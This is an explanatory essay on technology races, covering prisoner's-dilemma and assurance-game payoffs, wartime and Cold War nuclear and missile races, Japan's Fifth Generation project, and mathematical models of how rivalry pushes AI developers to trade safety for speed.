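# How competition between companies, countries and allies drives technology races, from nuclear weapons to AI

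## What a technology race is and why it can reduce caution

A technology race is a contest in which several actors try to reach the same technical goal and gain by being first or ahead. During the Second World War, physicists in the United States and Nazi Germany both looked for a way to make an atomic bomb. Today the most prominent example is artificial intelligence (AI). Companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, compete to build the most capable systems. Several openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most mental work as well as able people. The worry is that an actor that fears coming second may skip tests, safeguards or negotiations that it would have thought worth the time if it had no close rivals.

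In a technology race, much of the reward goes to whoever arrives first or holds the lead. Ordinary market competition leaves room for many winners. Several car makers can prosper for decades, and a firm that brings out a good car a year late still sells cars. In an arms race, two or more states build up weapons against each other, each comparing its stock with the other's, and neither reaches a point where it has finished. A technology race can lead to an arms race. The race to build the first atomic bomb ended in 1945 when the United States succeeded, and it was followed by a buildup of warheads that had no natural end.

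Researchers disagree about whether a technology race needs a finishing line. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that it does, noting that "there is no GDP race". They define an actor as racing to AGI when it makes decisions about AI mainly to get there before others. They judged in 2025 that no such race had begun, partly because governments were putting relatively little money into the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) also allow for a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead with no finishing line. This wider definition fits AI better, since a company can profit from a lead of a few months whether or not anyone reaches AGI. It also draws attention to the size of the lead, which matters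 because a leader far in front has less reason to trade safety for speed than one with a rival close behind.

Companies race for customers, investment and scarce researchers, while states race for security, influence and economic strength. Allied blocs, which are groups of states that have promised to defend one another or that coordinate their policy towards a common rival, race as well. In its AI plan of July 2025, the United States government described a race that "the United States and its allies" must win, as if they were a single team. But members of a bloc can want the same side to win and still disagree over what the technology is for or who gets the factories and profits. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, describe several overlapping races among states, firms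 and researchers, each with its own incentives.

### When competition works against care

Most competition benefits people by lowering prices and speeding up progress. With a technology as general as AI, the gains could be very large. Abraham and colleagues cite estimates of up to $17.1–25.6 trillion a year worldwide. A medicine that arrives five years sooner saves the people who would have died in those five years. Competition can even favour safety. Askell and colleagues point out that customers who can tell a safe product from an unsafe one will pay less for the unsafe one, and that a company selling it also risks its reputation, lawsuits and tighter regulation.

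Those pressures may fail when the reward for being first is large. An early company can patent its inventions or keep them secret, make it hard for customers to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and staff before others do. But late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge work arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. If that holds for AI, much of the danger goes away. They present their argument as an analysis of pessimistic cases, not a forecast.

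A big prize does harm mainly because being careful slows developers down. They have to test a system, study how people might misuse it, delay its release if the results are bad and sometimes abandon it altogether. A rival that skips these steps saves that time.

The remaining condition is that the harm falls partly on people outside the race. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars with a possible brake fault. A failure could have injured pedestrians and other drivers, who had bought nothing from Volkswagen and had no say in how much it spent on brakes. Economists call such harm an externality, and companies tend to spend too little on preventing it unless the law makes them pay. With AI, even customers can rarely judge how safe a complex system is.

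All three researchers worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper. They assume as a worst case that companies care only about profit, though they don't believe this is true. They also warn that the assumption can become self-fulfilling, because a company that expects only greed from its rivals has less reason to be cautious itself.

### Two payoff tables

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, makes the problem more exact. Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to be careful or to rush, without knowing what the other will do. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

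| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by rushing. So A does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore rush and get 1 each, though each would have got 3 if both had been careful. This situation is called a prisoner's dilemma. The outcome in which both rush is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing only its own choice.

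The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two suspects in separate cells, each of whom does better by confessing, although both would be better off if both stayed silent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), scholars usually credit the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who had two colleagues at RAND play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950. The colleagues sometimes cooperated, which makes sense because a player who expects to meet the same opponent again can reward cooperation and punish defection.

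In another version of this example, the only change is that rushing alone scores 2 instead of 4, perhaps because a hasty system is likely to fail and hurt its own maker.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A rushes | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to be careful, A now does better by being careful too, with a payoff of 3 rather than 2. If A expects B to rush, A still does better by rushing, with a payoff of 1 rather than 0. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both are careful and a worse one in which both rush, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if it is confident that the other will hold back too. *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (Hammond, 2008) credits the economist Amartya Sen with setting out the contrast in 1967.

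Suppose A thinks B will be careful with probability q. A's average payoff is then 3q if it is careful and 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, if it rushes, so care is better when q is above one half. In the first table, the average payoff from rushing is 1 + 3q, which is exactly 1 more than the payoff from care whatever q is, so reassuring A about B would not by itself make care the better choice.

A needs more confidence in B when losing the race would be worse. If the payoff for being careful alone is −4 instead of 0, because the winner would dominate the loser, A must be more than five-sixths sure that B will be careful before care makes sense. (In formal race models, "enmity" means how much worse an actor finds a rival's success than its own.) Care is also harder to justify when there are more players. In Sen's version, it is the best reply only if everyone else is careful. With five rivals, each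 independently 90 per cent likely to be careful, the chance that all five will be is only 59 per cent.

In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that states are more likely to cooperate when they gain little by exploiting others and lose little by being exploited, when joint restraint benefits them greatly and joint defection leaves them badly off, and when each expects the other to cooperate. Four decades later, Askell and colleagues reached nearly the same list for AI companies. These conditions correspond to the four payoffs in the table plus q, and nearly every proposal for calming a race is an attempt to change one of these five values.

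People do not always consider every outcome in the table, however. Jervis reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. Its author considered what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built and if both did, but left out the possibility that neither would. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money to end up no better off, but at least no worse off, so the memorandum favoured building.

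### The security dilemma

States find it especially hard to trust one another because no higher authority can make them keep their promises. This creates the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind, even if no state wants a fight. According to *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later assessment of Jervis's work, his central claim is that states with fundamentally compatible goals can still end up in competition and at war.

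In terms of the tables, the security dilemma can make two states in an assurance game behave as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma. Each takes a precaution, the other sees it as a rush, and q falls on both sides. Jervis thought the effect was weaker when defence has the advantage over attack and defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. The second condition is harder to meet than it sounds because, as he notes, states can disagree about what counts as defensive, and in 1932 the Germans called even French forts offensive.

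Military AI is hard to distinguish from civilian AI. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe observe that nuclear technology has visible facilities and a narrow range of uses, whereas civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. A data centre that designs drugs looks much like one that plans cyberattacks, and a foreign government would have to look deep into a rival's commercial and military secrets to tell which it was. Some states do want to dominate their neighbours, though, and reassurance is the wrong response to them.

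### What the AI contest is about

A current AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which the program works through enormous quantities of text, images or practice tasks while an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the results. A frontier model is one that is among the most capable yet built. Training one takes many thousands of specialised chips running together in data centres, which few organisations can afford. Because only a handful of firms can design and make the best chips, governments can try to slow a rival by restricting chip sales, as the United States has done with China.

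Many AI developers keep their models' weights private and sell access to the models. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the models. This lowers prices and helps those behind to catch up, which reduces the reward for being first. However, nobody can recall the copies if a danger is discovered later.

Superintelligence, the stage beyond AGI, is AI far better than people at mental work. The threshold for AGI itself is unclear. Abraham and colleagues define it as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum require AI to match the most competent humans in every cognitive field. Governments and companies could therefore disagree about whether someone has already won the race. They fear a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let its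 holder dominate all rivals, more than the AGI label.

### Which table fits AI

Much of the dispute about AI is over which of the two tables describes it. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, treats the nuclear build-up as the classic case of that game. A side loses 1 point by building the bomb, but if it gets the bomb first, it can take 2 points from the other. If both build, each loses 1 point and they end in a standoff. In that example, each side has only its opponent to fear. Many people who worry about AI also fear the technology itself, and a harm that would strike the winner too changes the payoffs.

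Abraham and colleagues show where the line falls. In their model two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. Being first is worth A, being second B, and x is the chance that a country at the normal pace still beats one that accelerates. If either accelerates, both suffer a cost c from a riskier AGI. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and an assurance game (they call it a coordination game) when the left side is smaller than c. Suppose that being first is worth 10 more than being second and that x is 0.2. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent, which is worth 3. If the expected damage is 2, each side accelerates; if it is 4, joint restraint can hold. A country that expects its rival to accelerate will do so in either case, because the model assumes that one reckless country is enough to bring the full cost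 down on both. If two were more dangerous than one, holding back might be the better reply even to a rival that rushes.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer a different argument that the AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma. After allowing for the risks of a race, they arrive at the payoffs in the first table above. They then cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the first to reach AGI may not dominate anyone if rivals are close behind or can steal the model. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only in the strict sense. Racing now pays the same as care against a careful rival and still pays more against a racing one, so an actor loses nothing by racing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a weak prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a stronger argument in a footnote, that a catastrophe such as human extinction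 may be much worse than a rival's victory. Including that in the table could lower the payoff for racing alone below 3, which would make care the better choice against a careful rival.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion from a more pessimistic starting point. The first version of the model is a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China that ends in mutual sabotage. Adding new weapons, repeated play or the option of striking first makes matters worse. Conditions for cooperation could appear once Root adds risks to humanity as a whole. The choice of payoff table therefore depends largely on how likely and how bad one thinks a shared disaster would be, and on whether the other side agrees.

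Sarah Kreps questions the assumption in the tables that the faster option is the more dangerous one. In her essay in the Kreps and colleagues collection, she argues that the main danger to peace is a long period in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have got and may miscalculate, and that a faster and more open race could shorten it. In the same volume, Miles Brundage argues that speed itself is the problem and already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open as well as fast, but competitors have obvious reasons to keep their progress secret.

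## Nuclear weapons and computing: races among enemies and allies, 1939 to 1992

In the first nuclear race, neither side knew how far the other had got. A month before the Second World War began, Einstein (1939) wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb. His evidence of German interest was slight. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American uranium experiments.

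Britain started the first bomb project after two refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated in March 1940 that 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, might be enough for a bomb. The much larger American effort, the Manhattan Project, began in 1942. It employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak and cost nearly $2 billion.

### The fear of a German bomb

*When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) places the peak of American fears of a German bomb in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no intelligence about the German programme, so he assumed that German scientists were as able as his own and might have started earlier. This was a sensible precaution,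 but it also strengthened his case for speeding up his own work.

German physicists knew much of what the Americans knew. But at about the time the Americans moved from research to production, the Germans decided that they could not spare the immense effort a bomb would take, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. Each side assumed that the other saw the problem as it did. The Americans therefore ran a crash programme to beat what was only a small research project, while the Germans felt no need to hurry. According to Time, Samuel Goudsmit, scientific head of the Allied mission that investigated the German work, told the US Senate after the war that leading German physicists had believed the Allies were even further from a bomb than Germany was.

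### A danger to everyone

In 1942 a small group of physicists at Berkeley considered a question from Edward Teller: might the heat of an atomic explosion make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to fuse more nitrogen until the whole atmosphere burned? J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be head of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, took the question to Compton. Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, worked through the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", he recalled in an interview published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015).

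The fire can spread only if fusion adds energy to the hot air faster than electrons in the air radiate it away. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the calculation in 1946. They chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger and still found that losses always exceeded gains. However, the ratio of losses to gains shrank at higher temperatures, to a minimum of about 1.6, according to the summary reproduced in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* Only a bomb far larger than any then planned could have produced such heat. They still called for further work, because their argument was complex and rested on few experiments.

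Compton reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. If so, he thought even the worst outcome of losing the race was better than a disaster that would strike everyone. Retellings differ on the odds he would have tolerated. Horgan gives one in three million, while Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives three in one million. Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there had never been any chance of ignition.

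The physicists took the question seriously, but it was an easy test of their caution. A few people could do the calculation while everyone else kept working, and the answer was reassuring. Nobody had to decide whether to wait a year for a better answer and risk letting Germany build a bomb first.

### Why the work continued

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while any doubt remained. In February the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November Goudsmit's team reached Strasbourg, where German physicists had been working. According to HistoryNet, the team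 found a trove of papers there, including letters from Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear scientist. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Wellerstein notes that Groves seems to have remained unconvinced until the Allies had captured the German scientists and equipment in spring 1945. Intelligence officers can rarely prove that a secret project does not exist, and Groves thought a German bomb so unacceptable that the remaining doubt could justify almost any action.

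Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined the project because he wanted to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In the *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves remarking over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. When it became clear that Germany had abandoned its project, Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Security officers had compiled a file accusing him of spying. They conceded that the file was worthless but still told him not to discuss his reasons for leaving. According to Wellerstein, Rotblat was the only scientist at the laboratory who left when the German threat faded.

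Rotblat wondered why others stayed. The most common reason he heard was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some colleagues hoped it would save American lives by shortening the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Most, he thought, were content to let others decide how to use their work. Robert Wilson, who headed a research division at Los Alamos, called a meeting in early 1945 to ask why they were still building a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. He recalls in the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview* that about twenty people came and Oppenheimer dominated the discussion. Oppenheimer argued that countries should know about the bomb before they met that April to set up the United Nations, since a peace organised in ignorance of it might not last. The group agreed to carry on, which Wilson later called a "rationalization".

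Their superiors had other reasons. In *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, Byers (2002) quotes a March 1945 note by Groves, which said that Germany's defeat would "remove the race element from the picture" but not the need to go ahead. Groves also thought that backing out would ruin the reputations of everyone who had authorised the project. Germany may never have been the intended target. IEER's *Always the Target* traces talk of using the bomb against Japanese forces to May 1943, when many of the scientists were still thinking only of Germany. According to the minutes Byers quotes, one advantage of targeting the Japanese was that they would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode.

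By 1945 some officials were already thinking about a contest with the Soviet Union. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told the physicist Leo Szilard that the bomb would make the Soviets more manageable. In June Szilard and other Chicago scientists warned that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race and make international control harder. A panel that included Oppenheimer and Compton disagreed, and in August the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

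### The missile gap

The next rival, the Soviet Union, did have nuclear weapons, but American analysts could not tell how many it could deliver. They first overestimated the number of Soviet bombers. In 1956 a U-2 spy plane photographed the bombers at one base, and analysts used that count to estimate the size of the whole force, not realising that all the bombers were there. The US Air Force responded by expanding its own fleet to more than 2,500 bombers.

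Worry then shifted, with good reason, to intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. According to the CIA's *Closing the Missile Gap*, the Soviet Union brought in 400 German scientists and technicians after the war and created a large rocket programme. In October 1957 it used a rocket designed as an ICBM to launch the first satellite, Sputnik. Analysts could estimate what Soviet factories might produce, but not what Soviet leaders had ordered. In 1960 American agencies forecast the following numbers of Soviet ICBMs on launchers, according to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

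| Agency | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |

The Air Force, which would operate the new American ICBMs, made the highest forecast. Robert McNamara, who became secretary of defence in 1961, said in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that it had misinterpreted very limited data, and he did not think it had been dishonest. The press went further. An American codebreaker recalled in the NSA's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* (1981) that newspapers had credited the Soviets with hundreds of ICBM launchers when the United States had none. John F. Kennedy made the supposed missile gap an issue in his successful 1960 presidential campaign.

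Spy satellites soon gave analysts a better view, and in September 1961 the *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) cut the estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 ICBM launchers. The true number was lower still, about four by the usual count. Soviet leaders had encouraged the mistake with propaganda that, according to the same document, had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength".

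The United States kept building missiles even though the government knew by late 1961, before it had built most of them, that the Soviets were behind. At a news conference that October, Kennedy listed a 14 per cent rise in the defence budget and an increase in nuclear delivery vehicles, but said nothing about the Soviet side, according to an account on the website Weapons and Warfare. By 1967 the country had deployed 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs. In his *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967), McNamara said that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. A mistaken count of Soviet missiles can explain the early rush, but explaining the rest also requires McNamara's point that planners insured against what the Soviets might build later. It was probably also hard for Kennedy to cancel missiles he had campaigned for.

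The Soviet Union then built up its missile force, as the Americans had feared. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, Soviet leaders made great economic sacrifices to match or exceed American missile deployments, and American analysts, who had earlier overestimated Soviet deployments, now tended to underestimate them. By October 1972 the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,527 ICBM launchers. This was an example of the security dilemma, though the Soviets had also helped start the cycle by boasting about missiles they did not have.

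### Britain, France and the American monopoly

Britain and the United States agreed in Quebec in 1943 to pool their work on the bomb, and British scientists joined American laboratories. But the Allies still did not fully trust one another. As the war in Europe ended, American officers hurried to seize Heisenberg's laboratory in south-west Germany before French troops arrived, although it was in the area assigned to France.

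In August 1946 President Harry Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which put nuclear technology under civilian control and ended the sharing of weapons information with other countries, including Britain. Few members of Congress knew about the secret Quebec Agreement. Senator Brien McMahon, who had sponsored the act, later told Winston Churchill that it would not have passed if Congress had seen the agreement. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided to build a bomb, and Britain tested one off Australia in October 1952.

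France moved more slowly. Its government authorised secret weapons work in the mid-1950s, and in April 1958 the prime minister, Félix Gaillard, ordered preparations for a test. Charles de Gaulle, who came to power soon afterwards, kept to the plan, and France exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960.

Both countries feared the Soviet Union, which had large armies in Europe and, from 1949, a bomb. But the American arsenal already deterred a Soviet attack, so this fear alone does not explain why they wanted weapons of their own.

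Britain also wanted the bomb for status. When British ministers discussed the project in October 1946, two of them objected to the cost. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, had just come from an uncomfortable meeting with Byrnes. An official later recalled that Bevin insisted on a bomb with a "bloody Union Jack on top of it". In 1954, as Britain considered a hydrogen bomb, a cabinet committee wrote of the need to "maintain and strengthen our position as a world power".

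Distrust of the United States probably did most to turn British and French interest in the bomb into national programmes. The British feared that the United States would retreat into isolation, as it had after the First World War, and Washington had shown with the 1946 Atomic Energy Act that it could end cooperation whenever it liked. The Suez crisis of 1956 had a similar effect on France. American pressure forced Britain and France to abandon their invasion of Egypt, and de Gaulle later doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris. Governments that build their own AI now have similar worries about depending on an ally.

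Differing values are the hardest of the four motives to find. The American, British and French governments broadly agreed that the bomb was for deterring the Soviet Union, but argued about who should control it. Scientists and governments disagreed more sharply over values. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to consider sharing the technology with all nations, including the Soviet Union, as a first step towards international control. Churchill angrily refused. In 1950 the French government dismissed the head of its atomic energy commission, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a communist who opposed work on nuclear weapons. Canada, another ally, chose not to build a bomb, although it had taken part in the wartime project and had the knowledge to continue.

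Britain's weapons also helped it win back American cooperation. It tested a thermonuclear design in November 1957, and in July 1958 the two countries signed an agreement to resume exchanging nuclear weapons technology. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan called this "the Great Prize". France got no comparable agreement with the United States.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year attempt to build machines that could reason. The project set off a race among allies in which no one feared attack. Its name referred to four earlier generations of hardware, from vacuum tubes to microprocessors. Engineers planned to run many processors in parallel and program them in logic, giving them facts and rules from which to draw conclusions. Japanese companies had a reputation for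 improving other countries' inventions, and the ministry wanted to show that Japan could lead.

Japan invited Britain to take part. A British delegation visited in October 1981 to look for ways to collaborate, but Britain set up its own programme, named after John Alvey, the engineer who chaired the committee that proposed it. The US Department of Defense started the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, and the European Community launched ESPRIT, a programme of joint research between companies and universities.

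| Programme | Budget | Main aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan, 1982–1992) | More than $400 million | Parallel computers that reason by logic | Working prototypes but commercial failure |
| Strategic Computing (US, 1983–1993) | $1 billion | Machine intelligence, with military uses such as self-driving vehicles | Advances in parallel computing, but no general machine intelligence |
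| Alvey (Britain, 1984–1990) | About £350 million | Better software, chips and knowledge-based systems | Closer ties between firms and universities, but no revival of the computer industry |
| ESPRIT (European Community, 1983–1998) | About 1.5 billion ECU for the first main phase | A stronger European information technology industry | Research partnerships across borders, but continued dependence on American and Japanese suppliers |

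(The ECU was the forerunner of the euro.)

The responses began within about two years, long before anyone could tell whether Japan's approach would work. American officials treated Japan's project as a challenge to their technological dominance, much as they had treated Sputnik. Ordinary commercial chips then improved so quickly that Japan's specialised machines lost most of their advantage, and few programmers outside the project took up its style of logic programming. In 1990 the Japanese company Fujitsu bought most of ICL, Britain's leading computer maker, which had used Fujitsu's technology for years. A national research programme did little to protect British computing from this ordinary commercial rival.

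The mistake cost little compared with the missile gap. It led to funding for useful research and encouraged some rivals to work together. American computer companies set up a joint research centre in 1982, and two years later Congress relaxed competition law to make such projects easier. No one had a strong reason to skip safety checks, because a disappointing computer would mainly hurt its maker's finances.

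### False beliefs and friendly rivals

All three American scares, over Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan, lasted longer or went further than the facts justified. But governments can also underestimate a rival. In July 1949 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first bomb in mid-1953, and the Soviets tested one the next month. Historians also have more reason to write about a famous false alarm than about an accurate estimate that nobody disputed. A mistaken belief can still be reasonable when someone first acts on it. Compton could not have known in June 1942 that Germany was about to give its bomb project a low priority, and waiting for proof could have been disastrous if he had been right. It is harder to defend how little changed after better information arrived, in 1944 and again in 1961.

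Allies had less reason to take great risks to beat each other. An American bomb might reduce Britain's influence, but it did not threaten to destroy London, and British ministers could take time to argue about the cost of building their own. Competition between allies could still be dangerous. In October 1957 a reactor at Windscale in north-west England caught fire and spread radioactive material across Britain and into Europe. Its managers had accepted narrower safety margins to produce more material for nuclear weapons, including the hydrogen bomb that ministers hoped would restore cooperation with the United States. Britain was also rushing because it feared the Soviet Union and expected limits on nuclear testing, so it is hard to tell how much of the risk came from wanting to impress an ally.

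## Mathematical models of races between speed and safety, 1979 to 2026

In the race for nuclear weapons, governments' caution depended on how close they thought their rivals were and how much they feared them. In historical cases, one of these factors rarely changes while the other stays the same, so researchers have built mathematical models in which they can vary each separately. They started with models of companies competing for patents.

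### Patent races

In 1979 the economist Glenn Loury published a model in which several identical firms compete for the same invention. Each pays for its research at the start, firms that pay more tend to succeed sooner, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. When more rivals join, each firm spends less because its chance of winning has fallen, but the invention still tends to arrive sooner because more firms are looking for it. A year later Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one assumption, so that firms pay for research as they go and stop once one of them wins. In their version, each firm spends more when it has more rivals.

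Either way, firms as a group tend to spend too much on research. Suppose a patent is worth 100 and one firm is sure to get it by spending 20. A second firm with an even chance of winning it can expect to gain 50 on average, so it will spend 20 too. Society then pays for the research twice and may get the invention only slightly sooner, since most of the second firm's gain is the first firm's loss.

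Other economists modeled the race step by step. Drew Fudenberg and colleagues showed in 1983 that even a small lead can make the follower give up, unless the follower can leapfrog the leader. In 1987 Christopher Harris and John Vickers found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that both try harder as the gap narrows.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on this work, but the original models leave out the main worry about AI, that a rushed invention could harm the losers as well as the winner. In those models, a firm that loses a patent race loses only its research money, and haste costs money without putting anyone in danger.

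### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) added the risk of a disaster that harms every team. In its model, n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random with every value from 0 to µ equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes the disaster.

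A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and every team gets 0 in a disaster. If a rival wins and its AI works, the other teams get 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to µ, so µ determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that drops every precaution gains one point in the race. If µ is 10, that point seldom changes the result, but if µ is 0.1, it outweighs any difference in capability.

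Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This can happen when a team knows its budget and staff but not how hard the problem is. All the teams are then in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n.

Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so the expected gain is εes/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous by ε, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

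es/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If µ/(en) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). Teams keep some safety because winning becomes less valuable as safety falls. With two teams and µ = 1, the probability of disaster is 1/2 when e = 1 and 0 when e = 0.5.

If each team knows only its own capability, x, its safety can depend on x. Assume that safety is some fraction k of capability, so that the team's score is (1 − k)x and the most capable team wins. A team with capability x then wins if the other n − 1 teams all fall below it, which has probability (x/µ)^(n−1). Cutting safety by ε gives it the score of a team whose capability is higher by ε/(1 − k). Its chance of winning rises by

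ε(n − 1)x^(n−2) / ((1 − k)µ^(n−1))

Winning instead of losing is worth ekx. Multiplying the two and setting the result equal to the extra risk, ε(x/µ)^(n−1), leaves

ek(n − 1)/(1 − k) = 1, so s = x/(en − e + 1)

which again cannot exceed 1. With two teams and e = 1, each sets its safety at half its capability. When µ = 1 the better of two random capabilities averages 2/3, so the winner's safety averages 1/3 and the probability of disaster is 2/3. At e = 0.5 it is 5/9. Weak teams take the largest risks, so the dangerous races are those in which even the best team is weak.

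When every team knows every capability, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the second best. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by dropping its own safety just below s − Δ. It would then get about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win. The second team gains nothing by overtaking if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least e. With two teams and µ = 1, the average gap is 1/3, and the probability of disaster at e = 1 is again 2/3. At e = 0.5, the leader is completely safe whenever the gap is at least 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time, and the probability of disaster averaged over all possible gaps is 5/12.

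The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when µ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race is safest when the teams know nothing. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a danger that comes from true information. Full information can also be more dangerous than private information, and the two carry equal risk in the top row only because µ is 1. At µ = 2, two teams with an enmity of 1 face no risk if they know nothing, a 33 per cent risk if each knows only its own capability, and a 42 per cent risk if each knows both teams' capabilities.

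These percentages depend heavily on µ, which nobody knows how to measure, and on what the teams know, so none of them is a forecast for AI. In the second row, telling each team its own capability raises the risk from zero to more than half.

### Allies and outside rivals

In the formula for teams that know nothing, enmity and the number of teams affect the risk only through their product, en. Two rivals with an enmity of 1 therefore run the same risk as four with an enmity of 0.5. Allies are likely to mind less if another ally wins, which lowers the risk, but each allied country that starts its own programme raises it. At an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0 to 3/5. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust and encouraging teams to merge.

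Adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capabilities and ability matters much more than cutting corners, because a larger field is less likely to consist entirely of weak teams. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five. But a newer model of firms racing to develop AI, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, supports the general worry about splitting up an industry (UChicago News, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*). In their model, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed.

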